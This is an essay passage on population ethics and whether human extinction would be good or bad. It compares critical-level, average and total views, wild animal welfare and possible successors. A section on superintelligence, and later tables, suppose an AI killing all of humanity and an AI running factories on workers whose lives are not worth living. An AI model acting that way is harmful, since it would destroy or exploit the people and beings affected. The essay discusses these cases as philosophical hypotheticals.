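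They construct one view that gives up only the last of these. If average welfare is above 5, a world's value is given by the critical-level formula with c set to 5. If the average is above zero but not above 5, the value is the average divided by 5, minus 1. If the average is zero or below, the value is total welfare minus 1. If nobody had lived before, Flourishing would be worth 1500, Unequal -0.2, Mediocre -0.6, Balanced -1 and Dystopia -1001.

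The formula doesn't assign a value to a world in which nobody ever lives, so anyone using it must stipulate how good a life has to be for a world containing only that life to be as good as an empty one. If that level is set at 5, the empty world is worth 0 and ranks above Mediocre, but if it is set at 0, the empty world is worth -1 and ranks below Mediocre and level with Balanced. On this view, whether a mildly good world is better than an empty one depends on a choice that the rest of the theory doesn't settle.

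### When everyone else sets the standard

Average utilitarianism ranks worlds by the average lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives. Past people count, so the rank of Extinction depends on how well their lives went. The table adds a hundred background lives to each future, first with an average welfare of +10 and then with -4. It also includes a slightly miserable world of a hundred people at -2.

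| Future | Overall average, background at +10 | Overall average, background at -4 |
|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 15 | 8 |
| Extinction | 10 | -4 |
| Unequal | 7 | 0 |
| Mediocre | 6 | -1 |
| Balanced | 5 | -2 |
| 100 lives at -2 | 4 | -3 |
| Dystopia | 0 | -7 |

If the past was happy, Extinction ranks second, above two worlds in which total future welfare is positive. It falls to second from last if the past was miserable, below a world in which nobody has a life worth living.

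Parfit's Hell Three illustrates the second result. Most people have lives much worse than nothing because sadistic tyrants make them suffer. The tyrants truthfully promise that if people have children, the children will suffer slightly less than their parents. On the average view, it would be better to have the children. Most population ethicists find this extremely implausible, but participants in experiments by Caviola and colleagues tended to prefer a larger miserable civilisation when its average was better.

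The average view also gives no weight to the number of people as such. A world with one person at +21 would be better than a world with any number of people at +20, if nobody else ever lived. If nobody ever lived, there would be no average, because we would have to divide zero by zero. A defender of the view could average over future people only, but then the value of immediate extinction would be undefined, and the view could not compare it with other futures unless we stipulated a value. Mediocre would rank above Extinction if we set that value at 0, but below it if we set it at 5.

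Variable-value views are a compromise between the total and average views. Like the one OscarD suggested to MacAskill, they multiply average welfare by a function of population size that levels off as the population grows. One such function is 1000n/(n + 1000), where n is the number of people who ever live. With 100 background lives at +10, Extinction is worth 909 and Mediocre 1,000, so it is better for Mediocre's people to exist. With 10,000 background lives at +10, Extinction is worth 9,091 and Mediocre 9,027, so it is better if Mediocre's people never exist.

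These views share the problem of Hell Three, because adding a less miserable person can raise a negative average. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, like OscarD, suggested using total welfare whenever the average is zero or below, which solves that problem. Blackorby and his co-authors object that someone still has to decide how many people make a population large. They doubt that anyone could choose a number without considering how many people the universe can support, which seems to be a fact about what is possible, not what is good.

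### What happens when the background is large

Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove that as the background population grows, average and variable-value views behave more and more like critical-level views with the critical level set at the background's average welfare.

The reason is easiest to see for the average view. If N background lives have an average of c, and we add n lives with an average of a, the overall average changes by

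n(a - c) / (N + n).

The numerator is the value that a critical-level view assigns to the added lives. When N is much larger than n, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the numerator determines the ranking.

Suppose the background average is 10 and we can add either one person at +60 or a hundred people at +11. With a critical level of 10, these additions are worth 50 and 100, so adding the hundred is better. On the average view, adding the one person is better if there are only ten background lives, because that raises the average by 4.5, while adding the hundred raises it by only 0.9. The options tie at 98 background lives, and above that adding the hundred is better on the average view too.

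The real background population is far larger. Tarsney and Thomas assume that at least 10^11 wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year, which gives at least 6.6 × 10^17 past lives. If all vertebrates have welfare, similar assumptions give 5 × 10^20 over the past 500 million years. A population of ten billion people, each living a century, would add up to only 10^17 lives over the next billion years. A civilisation that settled space could contain many more lives than either estimate for Earth's past. But the universe seems to be at least a hundred times the size of the part humanity could ever reach, so there may be many more lives beyond our influence, though Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident about this.

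One objection is that simple animals should count as less than one individual each. Tarsney and Thomas reply that even if we treat mice as typical mammals and scale them down by both lifespan and number of cortical neurons, the background population is still about 10^13, a thousand times the present human population.

Another way is to count only lives that our choices could still affect, or at least only lives in our future. This leads people with the same theory to work against each other. Suppose Ann, who chooses first, can create someone at 0 who will die before Ben chooses, or someone at -1 who will live afterwards. Ben can then create three people at +5 or one at +6. If Ann creates the person at 0, Ben ignores that life and creates the person at +6, which makes the average 3 for Ann. If she creates the person at -1, Ben has to count that life, so he gets the highest average, 3.5, by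 creating the three people at +5. Ann therefore creates the person at -1. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at +5, which has an average of 3.75 for Ann and 5 for Ben.

On the average view, a large background population makes human survival matter much more. Tarsney and Thomas assume ten billion people now at a welfare of 1, a possible future population of 10^17 at a welfare of 2, any background population having an average welfare of 0, and a 50% chance of a catastrophe that would prevent the future population from existing. They ask how much welfare each person alive today should give up to lower that chance by one in a billion. The answer is only two billionths of a unit with no background population, about four millionths with one of 10^13, and about 0.02, or 2% of each person's welfare, with one of 10^20. A critical-level view with c at zero also gives about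 0.02.

The result can also count against survival. If the background averaged 3 instead of 0, future people would lower the average, and the more of them there were, the worse survival would be. Tarsney and Thomas think that small, short-lived animals may make up most of the background, in which case its average is probably close to zero and plausibly a little below it. They also take seriously the possibility that most of it consists of members of advanced alien civilisations, whose lives could be very good or very bad. Mogensen points out that if the background average is slightly negative, human survival could be desirable even if future lives were, on average, slightly worse than nothing.

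Because of this convergence, average views also lead to the conclusions they were meant to avoid. If a vast background population has an average welfare of 0, adding enough people at +2 is better than adding the people of Flourishing. If the background average is +10, adding 251 people at +2 is worse than adding the hundred people of Dystopia, since the critical-level values are -2008 and -2000. Tarsney and Thomas find these results nearly as counterintuitive as the original conclusions. An average view can lead to either problem, depending on the background average, while a critical-level view with a fixed c leads to only one.

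### Wild animals and short-lived copies

A positive critical level also has consequences for beings whose lives are short or simple. Many wild animals produce enormous numbers of offspring, most of which die young. Mogensen thinks it plausible that the vast majority of animals fall below any critical level high enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion, even if their lives are worth living. Each of them would then make the world worse, and humanity's destruction of wildlife would no longer be much of a mark against it. (This matters for judging an extinction that leaves other animals behind.)

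Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005) proposed solving this problem by using lower critical levels for species whose members have less unified lives, and zero for species whose members live only in the present. That fits the second motive for critical levels, since an ant presumably has no long-term plans to interrupt, but it conflicts with the first. If the level is 5 for people and 0 for ants, then 1,500,001 ants at +0.001 are worth slightly more than Flourishing. Anyone who finds the repugnant conclusion hard to accept for people is unlikely to accept it for ants.

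Digital minds could raise the same problem on a larger scale. Hanson expects an economy of digital copies in which most of the labor is done by "spurs", copies that exist for minutes or hours, finish one task and then end. Suppose a billion spurs each have a lifetime welfare of +0.01. On the total view, they add 10 million to the value of the world. With c at 5, they subtract 4.99 billion, so an economy that depended on them would be a moral disaster even if every copy enjoyed its work.

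Mogensen notes that the boundaries between persons become unclear in such cases. If all billion spurs were episodes in the life of one person, we would subtract the critical level only once, and the total would be almost exactly 10 million. So on a critical-level view, the value of this future could depend more on how we count people than on their welfare.

### Choosing the level and locating zero

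Where to set the critical level depends on which comparisons between populations we are willing to accept, so measuring people's happiness more accurately wouldn't settle it. If the level is low, a huge number of lives only slightly above it can be better than Flourishing, while a high level means that large numbers of quite good lives can be worse than a few lives of agony. Blackorby and his co-authors consider the choice of a positive level the ethical decision that matters in practice, but no particular number follows from their argument.

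The critical level also has no meaning until we know where zero welfare is. If we moved the zero up by 5 and used the total view, we would rank the seven worlds exactly as we did with the old zero and a critical level of 5. But the new zero implies that the citizens of Mediocre have lives that aren't worth living, whereas the old zero and critical level imply that their lives are good for them but the world would still be better empty. The second claim is much stranger, and evidence that the citizens are glad to be alive would count against only the first.

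Blackorby and colleagues define a life at zero as one that is as good for the person as a life without any experiences. They avoid comparing it with never existing, because they think nobody can gain or lose by being created. Rabinowicz allows that comparison. A third approach sets zero at the point where a life's pleasures and pains cancel out.

These definitions can agree if only pleasure and pain matter, since a life without experiences has neither. They differ if other things matter too. A composer's pleasures and pains might exactly cancel out, even though she has devoted friends and writes great music. Her life is then at zero when measured by the balance of her feelings. But if friendship and achievement are good in themselves, her life is better than one without experiences, and so above zero by that definition. Someone might also think that a life without friendship or achievement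 is bad for the person who lives it. In that case, even an unconscious life would be below zero and couldn't serve as the reference point.

People also have different pictures of a life barely worth living. Blackorby and his co-authors associate the repugnant conclusion with a huge population in poverty. Mogensen, drawing on the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, raises the possibility that many people alive today have lives only barely worth living. If Tännsjö is right, the supposedly repugnant world might be much like ours. A critical level high enough to exclude it would then imply that an empty planet is better than one full of people living as many do now.

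## What extinction destroys and what it leaves behind

A real extinction would probably destroy more than the one in the running example, and leave more behind. It would end projects, traditions and humanity itself, which some philosophers value for reasons beyond total welfare. It might also leave behind animals, machines or a new species, whose lives would have a value too. So a particular extinction can be better or worse than the zero that writers assign it by convention.

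### Projects that need successors

Much of what people do depends on others carrying on afterwards. A medical researcher hopes that somebody will use her results, and a reformer hopes that just institutions will last. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks that many such activities would lose much of their value if humanity were about to die out. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), which Greaves reviewed, he gives four kinds of reason to care about later people:

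- Reasons of interest: the value of many present activities depends on humanity surviving long after the people engaged in them have died.
- Reasons of love: many people love humanity, and they are distressed at the thought of its destruction.
- Reasons of valuation: people value singing, friendship, jokes and acts of kindness, all of which would disappear with humanity.
- Reasons of reciprocity: later people depend on us to exist, and we depend on them for the value of what we do.

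Greaves doubts that these reasons are as independent of the usual utilitarian ones as Scheffler believes. If reasons of interest are self-interested, she finds it somewhat grotesque to give them much weight when the happiness of quadrillions of people is at stake. Scheffler rejects that reading, saying that future people matter to us, and not only because we have an interest in their survival. Greaves replies that reasons of interest then add nothing to the claim that future people matter. Reasons of love and valuation mostly describe the fact that people already care, without explaining why they should.

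Scheffler argues that present lives go better if humanity has a future, though Greaves isn't sure. If Scheffler is right, even a painless extinction makes the last generation worse off. If a hundred people each lose 3 units of welfare because their projects come to nothing, the total loss is 300 units, which the table of seven worlds omits.

Humanity can postpone this loss but can't avoid it, since some generation has to be the last. The philosopher James Lenman concludes that, from an impersonal standpoint, it makes no obvious difference when the loss occurs. Handfield, in *A good exit*, finds an asymmetry that favours delay. A later extinction benefits the generation that would otherwise have been last, and it doesn't make the new last generation worse off, because they would otherwise never have existed.

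### Reasons that reverse

Handfield thinks that this asymmetry will eventually cause trouble. In his model, the welfare of generation i in a history of n generations is

w_i(n) = p_i + s_i(n).

Here p_i stands for private goods, which a generation itself produces and enjoys, and s_i(n) for shared goods, which it gets from later generations continuing its projects. Either can be negative.

Suppose the first generation has private goods of 10, but conditions then become so harsh that every later generation has private goods of -8. Each generation gains 3 in shared goods if another follows it. If humanity stops after one generation, the total is 10. With a second generation, the first has 13 and the second has -8, for a total of 5. With a third, the figures are 13, -5 and -8, for a total of 0. Each added generation makes the history as a whole worse, even though it benefits the generation before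 it.

Handfield calls the first kind of reason partial, because it comes from people's attachment to their own projects, and the second kind impartial. He expects them to conflict if humanity lasts long enough. The Earth will become too hot to live on millions of years before the Sun swells and engulfs it, in about five billion years. People who had moved to other stars would face the same problem, and nobody could escape the heat death of the universe. At some point, then, all remaining lives would be wretched, so it would be better on impartial grounds if humanity ended sooner.

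This argument requires only the premise that lives below some level of welfare make the world worse. Handfield sets aside pessimistic theories about adding people because they would make his conclusion too easy to reach. But the argument is not a reason to hasten extinction now. Ten or twenty grim generations wouldn't be enough to justify that, because good ones might follow. Humanity would probably have some chance of recovery even after a nuclear war or severe climate change.

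Partial and impartial reasons could also conflict the other way round. People might foresee that their descendants would be happy but would replace everything their ancestors cherished with practices those ancestors would have hated. They might then prefer humanity to end, even though its survival would be impartially better. Handfield considers this less likely, because he doubts that values change so sharply from one generation to the next. He is more worried that people who ought to let humanity end will be unwilling to see it, because their own projects would come to nothing.

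### Preserving what is valuable

Scheffler's reasons of valuation resemble an attitude the philosopher G. A. Cohen called conservatism. A conservative in this sense wants to keep an existing valuable thing even if something more valuable could replace it. A museum director with this attitude would not destroy a good painting to make room for a slightly better one.

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick applies this attitude to humanity as a whole. He thinks humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, and that the right response is to sustain it. This would explain why many people want humanity to last for a very long time but don't want to fit as many people as possible onto the planet at once.

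Mogensen argues that conservatism supports survival less than its defenders claim. Greedy neutrality is one obstacle for anyone who also thinks added lives are neutral, but his other objections don't depend on it. Cohen wanted to preserve only things valuable on the whole, and he denied that an unjust institution qualifies just because it has some good features. If humanity's survival would bring so much suffering that the total view favours extinction, Mogensen takes this as strong evidence that humanity isn't valuable on the whole either.

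He also discusses Robert Nozick's remark that, after the Holocaust, the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy, because the species had lost its worthy status. The victims and people who had no part in the crime could reasonably object to this judgement. But the remark does show that remarkable capacities aren't enough to make humanity worth preserving, since people used the same capacities to organise the killing.

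Conservatives also have reason to preserve other species, which humans are destroying. Over the past 500 years, extinction rates for mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have been at least as high as in the five great mass extinctions, and total losses could become comparable to those extinctions in as little as three hundred years. New species may follow, as tropical rainforests did after the asteroid impact 66 million years ago, but that is little consolation to someone who wants to keep the species that already exist.

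### Duration and achievement

Some people think it is simply better for a species to last longer. Handfield tests this by imagining two histories with the same number of equally good lives, one with a population the size of New York City's that exists for a short time and one with a population the size of a large town's that exists for much longer. He sees no reason to prefer either. Lenman argues that dying young is a tragedy for a person, but human history has no natural length that an early extinction would cut short.

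A longer history might still allow greater achievements. Perfectionism is the view that excellence in art, science, politics or sport has value in itself, whether or not it makes anyone happier. Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that perfectionists should favour survival because the highest achievements would come in future centuries. Mogensen notes that Parfit seems to judge each history only by its highest achievements. By that standard, humanity would have no reason to continue once it had passed its peak.

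The philosopher Thomas Hurka thinks averaging achievement is more plausible than adding it up. Mogensen illustrates this with the director Francis Ford Coppola, whose film career might have been a greater achievement if he had retired in 1980, after *The Godfather* and *Apocalypse Now*. His later films aren't bad by ordinary standards, but they fall below the level he had set. If past generations averaged 10 on some scale of achievement and an equal number of future people would average 6, survival would lower the overall average to 8. A comfortable, unambitious future could therefore rank below extinction on this view, even if nothing in it were bad. Hurka also holds that repeating an achievement, such as climbing a particular mountain, is worth less each time. Unless there is a vast range of things to achieve, the achievements of a long-lived humanity would be bound to decline in value.

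It is unclear how to apply perfectionism over such long periods. Hurka's version defines excellence by the capacities essential to human nature, but human nature may change. In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, some of humanity's descendants have evolved into the Eloi, who are small and unintelligent. If excellence means fully developing one's own nature, the Eloi don't fall short by lacking science or art. Mogensen finds it hard to believe that there would be nothing to regret in this outcome.

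Extinction would also leave existing works of art to decay. Handfield doubts that their loss matters much apart from people's enjoyment of them. He imagines that a meteorite is going to kill everyone, but that if one person first suffered a painful kick in the shins, the contents of the Uffizi Gallery in Florence could outlast humanity by some years. He can't accept that preserving paintings nobody would see is worth the kick.

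### What these reasons could outweigh

If human survival has value beyond the sum of welfare, Balanced should rank above Extinction. The two tie on the total view, but in Balanced the species continues and people can carry on its projects. The case for ranking the machine world above Extinction is much weaker. If Handfield is right about the Uffizi, machines that maintained the museums would add almost no value. He does think later achievements could benefit us even if our species didn't produce them, provided there is cultural continuity. But it is debatable whether unconscious machines that continued human research would carry on a culture or only produce its results.

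Suppose survival adds 300 to the value of any future with people in it. Balanced then has a value of +300. A world of a hundred people at -2 rises from -200 to +100, so it ranks above Extinction. Dystopia rises from -1000 to -700 and still ranks below Extinction. Survival would have to add more than 1000 for Dystopia to rank above Extinction, and more than a billion if settling space multiplied Dystopia's population by a million. Frick's reason doesn't obviously get stronger as the population grows, since he values humanity itself and not the number of people.

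Mogensen would question even the case of the people at -2, because extinction is better there on the total view, and he thinks conservatism plausibly can't reverse that ranking. The bonus might also be negative in a dystopia. Handfield suggests that our own lives could go worse if our descendants committed terrible injustices or destroyed the art we left them. So the reasons for survival seem strong enough to break a tie between a neutral human world and an empty one, but they are least convincing in the worst dystopias, where they would have to outweigh the most harm.

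### Animals that outlive humanity

May (2018), in *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?*, tentatively suggests that human extinction would be a tragedy and might also be a good thing. He compares humanity to King Lear, who does wrong but keeps the audience's sympathy. Humanity's wrong is the harm it does to animals through climate change, habitat destruction and factory farming. In *5 Vital, Moral Questions About Perpetuating the Human Race*, a summary of his later book, May reports that a typical American eats nearly 22 pigs and about 1,560 chickens in a lifetime.

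May's essay weighs this harm against the art, science and sense of wonder that would disappear with humanity. He argues that it would be wrong to sacrifice even one innocent person to save Shakespeare's works. If a bomb threatened the Louvre, few of us would save the paintings instead of the visitors. He concludes that these goods can't justify the suffering of so many animals, unless there is a profound moral gap between animals and people.

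This test leaves out the great deal of human happiness that extinction would prevent, though May includes it in his later summary. And many people would refuse to sacrifice an innocent person for any purpose, so their answer about Shakespeare may be weak evidence of how much his works are worth. May doesn't conclude that people alive today should die for the animals' sake. He argues that living people have much to lose, whereas people who never exist have no lives to sacrifice.

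Current Affairs' *Against Human Extinction* (2018) asks why humans shouldn't just stop destroying the world. May's later summary also recommends reform, including fewer factory farms and policies that help poor people afford better food. The ranking depends partly on how likely reform is. Suppose the people of Mediocre, whose lives total +200, keep farm animals whose lives total -500. If the chance of ending the farms before they do any harm is p, the expected total is 200 - 500(1 - p), which is positive only if p is above 60%.

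Those figures exclude wild animals, which would survive many kinds of human extinction. Mogensen notes that an engineered pandemic is unlikely to wipe out animals distantly related to us, because pathogens don't spread easily between genetically distant species. On Ord's estimates, such pandemics account for a fifth of existential risk this century. Without people, farms would disappear and wild animals would take over the land.

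This example adds 8,000 wild animals to the world of Mediocre and its farms, and assumes there would be 10,000 if there were no people. The table shows total welfare if the average wild life is slightly good and if it is slightly bad.

| Outcome | Wild lives average +0.2 | Wild lives average -0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| People survive and keep their farms | 1300 | -1900 |
| Only humans die out | 2000 | -2000 |
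| All sentient life dies out | 0 | 0 |

If wild lives are good, the extinction of humans alone is the best of the three outcomes and the extinction of all sentient life is the worst. If wild lives are bad, the order reverses. At an intermediate average of -0.1, losing only humans (-1000) is better than survival (-1100) but worse than a planet with no sentient life. The result also depends on how well people live. If they lived as well as those in Flourishing, wild lives would have to average more than +0.75 for human extinction to be an improvement.

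Nobody knows which column is closer to the truth. Many wild animals die young, which suggests that their lives may not be worth living. But researchers have too little evidence about their welfare to be confident, and the answer probably varies between species. May grants that nature is hardly peaceful, but replies that no other animal causes as much suffering as humans do. Even if he is right, we still wouldn't know whether the animals that replaced us would have good lives.

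### Later species and distant civilisations

Human extinction might not end civilisation on Earth for good if other animals survived. If the planet stays habitable for another billion years, another intelligent species could evolve. Suppose there is a 30% chance that such a species would create a world as good as Flourishing. Leaving wild animals aside, human extinction would then have an expected value of 600, so the loss compared with Flourishing would be 1400 instead of 2000. A 30% chance that the species would create Dystopia instead would reduce the expected value to 300.

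Mogensen describes one reason to prefer that humans remain in charge. Present human values are no doubt mistaken in many ways, but improving them might offer a better chance of a good future than leaving the planet to indifferent nature or to the unknown values of a later species. It is hard to find evidence for this judgement about likelihood. A new species might treat other animals better or worse than humans have.

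According to Greaves, the extinction of life from Earth would still be a catastrophe if unrelated alien civilisations already existed elsewhere and survived, because what matters is how much value is lost, not its share of the universe's value. If the aliens' lives are worth 5000 in total, losing Flourishing reduces the value of the universe from 7000 to 5000, which is the same loss of 2000 as if there were no aliens. The loss would be different only if human extinction changed what the aliens did, for instance by letting them settle planets that humans would otherwise have used.

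### Successors

Émile Torres (Salon, 2023) distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* disappears forever, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. Most people mean terminal extinction when they talk about humanity dying out. On the total view, final extinction is usually the greater loss, because successors could have good lives.

Greaves gives two reasons why human extinction would plausibly be a much greater loss than the extinction of another species. Humans have a greater capacity for welfare than members of most other species, and only humans have the intelligence to raise living standards through technology or, perhaps, settle other planets. Successors might have both properties, whether they were our evolved or genetically enhanced descendants, artificial minds, or a rival species that took our place. In that case, Greaves argues, replacing *Homo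 sapiens* need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Flourishing would have the same total welfare if its hundred people belonged to another species. For the same reason, leaving an uninhabitable Earth would not be a catastrophe if everyone lived equally well elsewhere.

This is why Greaves defines extinction by intelligent, sentient life rather than by species. But intelligence and sentience can belong to different beings. Suppose an AI that feels nothing outlives humanity and then creates a vast number of beings with wonderful lives. If those beings aren't intelligent, no one in this future is both intelligent and sentient. Extinction has then occurred by her definition, yet the future could be extremely good. Greaves says it matters more fundamentally that large numbers of beings have high welfare throughout the long future.

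People who value survival for different reasons may disagree about which successors count. Mogensen imagines billions of digital minds, derived from scans of human brains, that keep a human psychology after the last biological human has died. Many people would hesitate to call this extinction. A conservative will want successors to resemble present people, mentally and physically, and may exclude radically alien descendants. Someone who mainly wants good values to guide the future could accept very strange descendants, as long as they had changed for good reasons. *‘Humanity’* notes that Frick ends by asking what the survival of humanity means. According to that paper, people usually think of humanity as something like a corporate body that is independent of its members, rather than as just all living humans.

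### Extinction caused by a superintelligence

Almost everyone agrees that it would be terrible if a superintelligent AI killed more than eight billion people. They disagree about whether the absence of people afterwards would make it worse, make no difference, or be an improvement.

On the equivalence view, only the way humanity dies out matters. If an AI used sound arguments to persuade everyone not to have children, without coercion, nothing bad would have happened. If it attacked people with drones and engineered viruses, the result would be the worst catastrophe possible, because nothing could kill more people. If it killed everyone instantly and without warning, the verdict would depend on whether death can harm people who never feel it coming. Extinction might also cause a special kind of suffering, because people could not truthfully console each other, as they can in an ordinary disaster,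 that the world will go on.

Others, like Parfit, count the loss of the future as an additional harm, so they could regard even an extinction that everyone had freely chosen as an immense loss. But they disagree about whether the AI could count as a successor. Bostrom defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, which would include the AI, so it could kill every human being without causing human extinction. A stricter definition requires descendants to have a moral status at least comparable to ours, which an AI without feelings might lack.

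Some people believe that the world would be better without humans, because human misery and the human destruction of nature would end. Most of them would still condemn the killing of everyone alive, and Benatar accepts extinction only if it happens because people stop having children. The benefit to nature also depends on what the AI does next, since other animals would die too if it took the planet apart for raw materials.

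### What different extinctions leave

The table below uses the total view and counts only what exists after humanity is gone. It assigns a value of zero to a future without sentient beings. It leaves out the deaths themselves, any aliens, and reasons for humanity to survive other than welfare. If AI causes the extinction, the table counts no surviving wild animals.

| How humanity dies out | What remains | Value |
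|---|---|---|
| A disaster kills all sentient life | Nothing sentient | Zero |
| A pandemic kills only humans | Wild animals | Above zero if their lives are worth living on average, below zero if they are not |
| Everyone chooses to have no children | Wild animals | The same as after the pandemic |
| A pandemic kills only humans, and another intelligent species evolves | Wild animals and a new civilisation | Above or below zero, depending on the total welfare of both |
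| *Homo sapiens* evolves into a new species whose members live as well as people in Flourishing | The new species, leaving other animals aside | Above zero |
| An AI without feelings replaces all life and creates nothing that can feel | The machine world | Zero |
| An AI without feelings replaces all life and creates many beings who flourish | The new beings | Above zero |
| An AI replaces all life and runs its factories with workers whose lives are not worth living | The workers | Below zero |

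## Whether survival is worth the risk of a dystopia

If an extinction is prevented, many futures could follow, including Flourishing and Dystopia. So someone who ranks Flourishing above Extinction and Extinction above Dystopia still has to decide whether this gamble is better than Extinction. That depends on how likely each future is and how much weight the bad ones should get.

### Break-even odds

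Suppose survival leads either to Flourishing, worth +2000 on the total view, or to Dystopia, worth -1000. If p is the chance of Flourishing, survival has an expected value of

2000p - 1000(1 - p),

which is positive when p is above one third. With a critical level of 5, the two worlds are worth +1500 and -1500, so p has to be above one half. The table adds negative utilitarianism and two views that give suffering extra weight. The extra weights, 1.6 and 3.1, come from the experiments in which Caviola and colleagues asked how many people must be happy for a world to be worth having.

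| View | Flourishing | Dystopia | Survival beats Extinction if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 2000 | -1000 | 33% |
| Suffering counts 1.6 times | 2000 | -1600 | 44% |
| Critical level of 5 | 1500 | -1500 | 50% |
| Suffering counts 3.1 times | 2000 | -3100 | 61% |
| Negative utilitarianism, pure lives | 0 | -1000 | never |

Middling worlds complicate this. Suppose survival brings a 10% chance of Flourishing, a 70% chance of Mediocre and a 20% chance of Dystopia. On the total view, the expected value is 200 + 140 - 200 = +140. With a critical level of 5, it falls to 150 - 210 - 300 = -360. Most of the fall comes from Mediocre, which now counts as a bad outcome, rather than from Dystopia.

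The odds that matter are those in worlds where somebody averts an extinction. MacAskill and Trammell warned that dangerous worlds may be worse run than average, so p could be lower there.

### Arguments about the real odds

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz mostly assume the total view. They also assume that nearly all future value or disvalue lies in scenarios where humans or their descendants settle space, because these contain by far the most beings.

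They begin by asking what would happen if today's world simply spread to other planets. They think that most human lives are worth living and that most factory-farmed animals' lives are not. Wild animals are the hardest case, because there are about 10,000 times as many wild vertebrates as humans, and at least 100 million times as many insects and spiders. In their mathematical model, the future is good if each being counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but bad if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. If a human has a million times as many neurons as an insect, the human counts for a million insects under the first method but only a thousand under the second. They conclude that extrapolating from today's world leaves it unclear whether the future would be good or bad.

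Their main argument for optimism is that future agents will probably care about some of the things we value, or about things we are neutral towards, and are very unlikely to value exactly what we think is bad. If these agents are powerful enough to get what they want, they will therefore produce more good than bad on purpose.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also accept two of the reasons negative utilitarians give for not wanting humanity to die out: aliens, a later species or an uncontrolled AI might do worse with space than humans would, and humans might relieve suffering elsewhere. They add that much of the work that prevents extinction also prevents smaller catastrophes and encourages countries to cooperate. They judge that preventing extinction is somewhere between neutral and extremely good on most consequentialist views.

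DiGiovanni replied that the expected value isn't robustly positive. One of his objections is to the total view, which implies the "very repugnant conclusion". In the running example, adding 300,001 people at +0.01 to Dystopia's hundred miserable people brings the total to +2000.01, so the total view ranks that world above Flourishing. DiGiovanni thinks this is a good reason to take seriously suffering-focused views, on which a future can be bad even if happiness greatly exceeds suffering.

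His other objections are about what is likely to happen:

- Moral progress may not prevent new kinds of harm. Someone in 1921 who expected progress to reduce the suffering that humans cause would have been badly wrong, because of factory farming.
- Good futures may be harder to produce than bad ones. If a good life needs freedom, friendship, knowledge and much else together, most futures will lack something, whereas intense pain is bad by itself.
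- Humans might spread wildlife to other planets or simulate it. A one-in-a-million chance of doing so on the scale of a million Earths adds one Earth's worth of wild animals in expectation, as many as extinction would leave behind.
- The threat of other settlers favours human survival only if they would be bad enough. If human settlement is bad and there is a 25% chance that someone else would settle space after a human extinction, their settlement would have to be more than four times as bad as ours.

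The reply about other settlers seems to deserve the most weight for anyone who already expects human settlement to be bad, because nobody has evidence about how aliens would behave. The point about complexity is weaker on the total view if happiness alone can make a life good, since happiness may be no more complicated than pain.

Anthis thinks both sides of this exchange rely on too few arguments, and lists 23. Six are reasons for optimism, six for pessimism, and the other eleven could count either way. The table shows the five optimistic arguments that have a pessimistic counterpart.

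| Subject | Reason for optimism | Reason for pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| History | Violence, disease, poverty and oppression have declined | Humans have a very bad record of harming each other and animals |
| Intentions | Technology gives people more control, and they want good things more than bad ones | People also want power, status, revenge and novelty, and cause harm to get them |
| Evolution | Selection can favour altruism and concern for later generations | Selection favours the spread of genes, often at the expense of welfare |
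| Power | Beings that can suffer may be able to protect their own interests | Beings that can suffer may be powerless |
| Dealings between agents | Cooperation benefits the agents who take part | Agents can threaten to create suffering unless others give in |

One reason for optimism, he adds, is that future beings may discover objective moral truths, if there are any, and act on them. A reason for pessimism, he adds, is that people with great material wealth can still be very unhappy. He thinks the expected value of the future would have to be highly positive, not just slightly positive, to justify making extinction prevention the priority, because people could work on improving the quality of future lives instead.

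### How weak the evidence is

Some of the premises in this dispute are moral, such as how much suffering counts and whether creating happy people improves the world. The others are empirical and concern how many animals and digital minds will exist, whether those minds can feel, what future agents will want, and who would settle space if humans didn't.

There is very little evidence for any of the empirical premises. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that people have about 200 years of industrial history from which to predict perhaps 500 million years on Earth, and much longer elsewhere. Even the recent trend is ambiguous. Anthis cites a long-running American survey in which happiness has changed little since 1972, apart from a dip during the Covid-19 pandemic, even though material living standards have risen.

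The same facts can also support opposite conclusions. Anthis lists two readings of factory farming. It looks like an unintended side effect of wanting cheap meat, which suggests that people don't want to cause suffering. But people could end it and choose not to, which suggests that their intentions are part of the problem. With evidence like this, it is hard to rule out either a 20% or an 80% chance of Flourishing. On the total view, extinction is better if the chance is 20%, and survival is better if it is 80%.

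In March 2025, the EA Forum held a debate called Existential Choices. Readers placed themselves on a scale from disagreement to agreement with the claim that, on the margin, it is better to work on reducing the chance of extinction than on increasing the value of futures where humanity survives. The voters were self-selected people interested in effective altruism, so the poll is evidence of their opinions, not of the odds of a dystopia. The question also differs from whether survival is worth the risk, since someone certain that survival is good could still vote for improving the future if they thought that work was more neglected.

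### Choosing extinction later

A common reply to this uncertainty is that humanity should survive for now and decide later. Survivors could learn more about ethics and their prospects, and they could still choose extinction if the future looked terrible, whereas extinction can't be reversed. Economists call the benefit of keeping both choices open "option value".

Option value could be large. Suppose the chance of Flourishing is only 30%, so survival has an expected value of 600 - 700 = -100. If people can foresee Dystopia and choose a painless extinction instead in a fraction q of the cases where it would otherwise happen, the expected value becomes

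600 - 700(1 - q).

This is positive when q is above one seventh, so people would need to escape only about 14% of dystopias for survival to be worth the risk.

But q is likely to be lowest in the worst worlds. Only the ruler could end a permanent tyranny, and the ruler wouldn't want to, even though the victims would. An AI that runs its factories with suffering workers wouldn't consult the workers. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that most of the expected disvalue comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than people could today. They conclude that the option value is small, even though they favour preventing extinction. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future*, agrees that it is small.

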